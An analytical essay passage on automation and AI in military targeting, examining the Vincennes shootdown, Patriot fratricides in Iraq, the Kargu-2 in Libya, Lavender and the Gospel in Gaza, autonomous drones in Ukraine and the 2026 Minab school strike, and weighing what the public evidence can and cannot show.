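The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) is unusually informative because the ship's computers had recorded the radar data and every button the operators pressed. Investigators could compare what the consoles displayed with what the crew said. The airliner was climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and sending the code the airport tower had assigned to it, but the crew believed an F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

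The misidentification probably began when an operator checked the aircraft's identification code with his equipment set to receive signals only from a fixed distance. He had set it to the distance of the airport, and the setting didn't change as the aircraft moved. The equipment picked up a code that Iranian F-14s used. The Iranian air force also used the airport, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the approaching plane might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label.

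The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. Shortly before the launch, a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Medical experts suggested that he was so sure of an attack that his mind rejected data that didn't fit. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

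The sensors worked, but the large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched couldn't show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted to check it had to look at a smaller readout. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended finding a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

Decisions made before that morning also made the crew's mistakes more dangerous. The task force's rules labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer into the adviser's seat, which left a less experienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check. Rogers was busy with a gun battle against Iranian boats and learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire.

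The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft was approaching, hadn't answered warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. If Crowe was right, a better altitude display probably wouldn't have saved the airliner. A fully automatic Aegis might not have saved it either. The software would have registered that the aircraft was climbing, but if programmed with the task force's rule, it could still have fired for the reasons Crowe listed.

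Crowe also held Iran principally responsible, partly because Iranian boats had started the fight. He acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian territorial waters, which weakens that claim. Nobody on the ship was punished. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported at the time that the Pentagon admitted mistakes on board but blamed Iran's actions, and the defense secretary ordered an administrative censure withdrawn.

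### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computers classify what the radar detects and show the results to the crew as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In automatic mode, Patriot can launch interceptors unless the crew stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

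This time the error began with the software, which took the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the much narrower threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed too. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had not prepared them well to recognise a false alarm.

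*Army of None* (2018), by the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, attributes the F/A-18 case to a misunderstanding about the launchers. A commander ordered them to be ready in case the missile was real. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The crew could have stopped it, but nobody had understood that readying the launchers would make the system fire.

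In the main American review, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed the way the Army had combined people and software. It found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had in mind, but in Iraq, Patriot crews faced nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic.

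Patriot performed well in its main role, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting. The panel counted eight of those engagements as certain successes and one as probable. Adding the two friendly aircraft brings the total to 11 engagements, which explains the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure that 18% of engagements were friendly fire.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. More control would probably have prevented the automatic launch, but the crew that shot down the Tornado would also have needed better information. Communications between air-defence systems were so poor that a battery could be almost cut off, and the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had already performed badly in exercises. An operator who has only an icon, a minute to decide and no second source can do little more than guess.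 The panel warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, and its full report is secret.

CNAS (2017) treats the Patriot shootdowns as a lesson in how people and automated weapons work together. The Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake and overlooked accurate data. Telling operators to trust machines less would have helped the Patriot crews but not the Vincennes crew. In both cases, someone needed a quick way to notice that two pieces of information didn't agree.

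### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many journalists reported in 2021 that a drone in Libya was the first machine to hunt people down on its own. Their source was a report to the Security Council by a UN panel of experts, which described fighting in 2020 between the government in Tripoli and forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar.

The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, as an example of the autonomous weapons involved. These weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which the panel called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

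This is evidence about what the weapon could do, and perhaps about how its users had programmed it. But the panel didn't identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or anyone who died in one. Its sentence about the pursuit covers remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous weapons. A munition needs no data link to follow a truck its operator has already marked, so the lack of a link doesn't prove that the software selected the truck. The word "find" does suggest, though, that the munition searched for targets.

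The manufacturer, STM, had advertised autonomous features. After the report attracted attention, its chief executive said that the drone attacks only if an operator presses a button. Both claims served the company's interests. A flight log or an operator's testimony could settle the matter, but neither appears to be public. The drone may have attacked autonomously in Libya, and it may have made mistakes, but both remain unproven.

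### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Lavender and the Gospel are Israeli decision-support systems. According to investigations by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call in 2023 and 2024, the Gospel recommends buildings to attack and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. The dispute is about how carefully officers checked the recommendations before aircraft bombed the targets.

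Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to the journalist Yuval Abraham. They said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The army had checked a sample by hand, found that about 90% of the people in it were linked to militant groups, and approved the system for wide use. One officer said that after the approval he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the person was a man.

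At 20 seconds per name, a single officer could check 180 names an hour, and all 37,000 in about 206 hours. If the 90% accuracy figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. These figures don't show how many of them died, because the army didn't attack everyone on the list, and some officers may have checked more thoroughly. Checking the person's sex would catch some mistakes but wouldn't distinguish a fighter from a male civil servant with the same name.

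The army denied this account. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants, that the system is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and that analysts must examine each target independently. It didn't publish records showing how long those examinations took. The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence officer, in a 2023 talk, had described using machine learning to find Hamas squad commanders during the fighting of 2021. The army's denial may be true of Lavender, but the talk makes it hard to accept for Israeli intelligence as a whole.

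There is better evidence that AI increased the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system produced 100 in a day during the 2021 fighting.

Some of the reported harm came from commanders' decisions more than from software. The officers said that commanders allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a single junior militant, and often bombed suspects at home because they were easier to find there. The army said that it assesses proportionality for each strike. If the officers are right, many civilians would have died even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone.

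The accounts don't establish that either system attacked anyone without a person's approval. They do describe people working much like the officer who approves forty map symbols an hour, but with about 20 seconds for each approval instead of her 90.

### Drones in Ukraine

Jamming is the main reason weapons in Ukraine are becoming more autonomous. Pilots steer small attack drones by video and often lose the picture in the last few hundred metres, because the enemy is jamming the signal or because hills and buildings block it near the ground. Engineers have developed software that steers the drone over this final stretch once the pilot has marked a vehicle on the screen.

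In a CSIS report on Ukraine's AI-enabled warfare, Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An army would then need fewer than two drones for each hit, instead of five to ten. The advantage is large enough to explain the demand for the technology, though the figures come largely from people who develop or use it.

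Such drones are semi-autonomous, and their use is well documented. In 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits that let drones lock on to a target and follow it. Ukraine said it produced more than two million drones in 2024, so the kits would equip only a small fraction of a year's output at that rate. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many drones on either side have any autonomy.

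The evidence for weapons that choose their own targets is much weaker. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could use AI to search for and select targets, and published details of the electronics from captured examples. The electronics are powerful enough to make the claim plausible, but they don't show whether a person or the drone selected the target on a given flight. Both sources also had an interest in making these claims, since Saker wanted customers and Ukraine has reasons to publicise Russian weapons that look threatening.

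| Type of guidance | Who selects the target | Effect of jamming | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio control | The pilot, who steers until impact | The pilot may lose the drone | Extensive |
| Fibre-optic cable | The pilot, who steers until impact | None on the control link, though the cable can break | Extensive |
| Homing on a marked target | The pilot, shortly before impact | The drone can finish the attack | Extensive |
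| Search for a type of target | The software | The drone can keep searching | Claims by a manufacturer and by Ukrainian intelligence |

Independent observers don't appear to have verified any attack of the last type, though one may well have happened without outsiders knowing. Anews noted in November 2026 that public information often doesn't establish how much people were involved in individual attacks.

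The fibre-optic drones show that an army can overcome jamming without letting software choose the target. They trail a thin cable that carries the video and commands, so the pilot keeps full control. The cable limits their range and manoeuvres, but both sides have used them in large numbers. Homing is another solution to jamming that leaves the choice of target to a person. An army could have other reasons to let drones search by themselves, such as a shortage of pilots or a wish to attack areas where no signal reaches. The example munition serves the second purpose, because an officer can launch it without knowing where the radars are.

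Homing also makes mistakes harder to investigate, because it is difficult to tell from the wreckage whether the pilot marked the wrong vehicle or the software lost the right one and switched targets.

### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned it with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

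That morning, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, reports that at least 157 people were killed, most of them children. Weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of an American Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to a target people have chosen in advance. No autonomous weapon was involved, and the question about AI is whether it helped put the school on the target list.

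Most of what is public about the cause of the strike comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. The school had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By about 2017, walls separated it from the military area, and satellite images from the following year show a football field and brightly painted buildings. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a separate system, and the main targeting database still listed a military facility. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises these details from a Bloomberg investigation.

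Journalists disagreed at first about AI's role. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. According to Military Times, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited former military officials who blamed out-of-date data that people had compiled and fed into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Military Times that the main problem was "how close the military object was to the school". He had no inside knowledge, and later reports suggest he was wrong, because the database listed the school itself as military.

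AI plays a larger part in Bloomberg's later account, in which officials said some Central Command staff had relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence. Maven helped planners do in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no one from those teams reviewed the site.

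These accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake by failing to update a database. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff's faith in the AI then made that mistake harder to catch. None of the published accounts appears to establish that Claude or any other model proposed the school as a target, or that staff would have checked the site properly without AI.

According to The Free Press Journal, Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for supplying the data or finding errors in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. That division of duties may match its contract, but if the staff thought Maven checked for such errors while Palantir thought the military did, nobody was checking. After the strike, the company added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools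 said they had already found some anomalies.

A simple check might have been enough. In June, Bloomberg reported that targeting experts had suggested automatically comparing proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any contradictions to a person. Such software would be useful even if it never recommended a target.

The pace of the strikes made it harder to check each target. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That is about 42 an hour, close to the imaginary officer's approval rate, although many people shared the work and planners had already prepared some of the targets. Even if software reduces the share of targets that are wrong, a force that strikes many more targets can still make more mistakes.

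A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the American government had still not formally accepted blame or released the results of its inquiry, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times, October) reported that officials meant to withhold the findings until at least after the elections. The House committee's defence bill and the Senate's draft both contain provisions to force their release. As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published them.

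### What outsiders can't learn from combat

A list of accidents doesn't include the attacks that went as planned, so it can't provide an error rate. Even when the totals are public, the error rate depends on what one counts. The Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements, a very high rate, but that was only two of some 41,000 friendly flights. An army deciding whether to switch on automatic mode needs both figures. Armed forces rarely publish either, partly because an enemy could learn from them which weapons to fear.

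Published hit rates count a strike as a success if the drone reaches the vehicle its pilot marked, even if that vehicle was an ambulance. The estimates from Ukraine are therefore some evidence of how well the guidance works, but not of how often pilots choose a lawful target.

Which mistakes become known depends heavily on who died and where. An army will notice a missing fighter jet and question everyone involved. Reporters and researchers could investigate the Minab strike because it hit a school in a city and they had videos, satellite images and fragments to examine. Suppose two weapons each hit ten wrong targets, one in a city, where outsiders confirm eight of the mistakes, and the other along a front line, where they confirm one. In the public record, the first weapon would look eight times as dangerous.

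It is equally hard to know how soldiers would have performed without the machine. Ramos ordered his platoon to fire at the wrong place in 2009 without any AI, and armies bombed civilian buildings because of outdated maps long before Maven. An investigator would need records from similar campaigns with and without Maven to know whether it made such mistakes more or less common.

The best evidence about what a person did comes from the machine's log. After the Vincennes fired, the ship reported to its headquarters that the aircraft had been descending, and several crew members sincerely remembered it that way. Investigators established from the ship's tapes that it had been climbing. No comparable records are public for Libya, Gaza or Ukraine.
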